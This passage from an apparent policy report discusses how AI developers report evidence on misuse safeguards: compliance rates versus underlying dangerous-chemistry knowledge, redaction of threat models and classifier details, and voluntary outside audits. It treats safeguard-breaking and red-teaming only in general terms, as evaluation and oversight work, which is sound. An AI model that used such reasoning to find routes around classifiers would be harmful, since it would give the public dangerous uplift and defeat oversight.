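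A tester should also report results with and without the safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* shows why with a small comparison of older models. OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro both complied with fewer than 15% of dangerous chemistry requests, but on a test of the underlying knowledge, o1 scored 70–75% and Gemini about 45%. Someone who broke o1's safeguards would therefore probably get better answers than someone who broke Gemini's, which the compliance rates alone don't show. Anthropic provides both kinds of evidence for the cyber capabilities of its latest models by measuring Mythos 5.1 without safeguards and attacking Fable 5.1 with them.

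### What developers keep private

Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. An attacker could use a list of the questions a classifier must block to work out which steps matter most in building a weapon. Nasr and colleagues found that knowledge of a defence can also make it easier to beat. Anthropic says it redacted its 2025 report to protect such information, along with company secrets and unfinished analyses. AISI accepts that some details are commercially sensitive and suggests that developers show the full argument to trusted reviewers and publish a redacted version. AISI also withholds some of its own methods because its work is sensitive.

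Redaction can hide the most important assumptions behind a claim about a safeguard. Anthropic kept the details of its threat models private, so outsiders can't fully check its assumption that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It also withheld its evidence that the safeguards work on other companies' platforms.

But a developer could publish all nine items on the list above without revealing a working attack. Hours of testing, false positive rates and the number of rejected breaks are of little use to someone trying to build a weapon. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that concern about dangerous information is unlikely to explain all the secrecy around tests of biological capability.

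Outside auditors could check some of the evidence that has to stay private. In a voluntary accord signed with President Trump in September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire them by December 31, 2026. The companies also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that there is no penalty for missing the deadlines.

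Each company will hire its own auditor, so independence will depend partly on whether the auditor can publish criticism without losing the job. The auditor's access matters just as much. An auditor who can read the unredacted safety case, choose the red-teamers and compare the total number of exchanges with the number the classifiers scored could find a weak assumption or a route the classifiers don't cover. If the auditor checks only whether the company followed its own procedures, the audit could confirm that a red-team exercise took place, but not that the classifier is hard to break.
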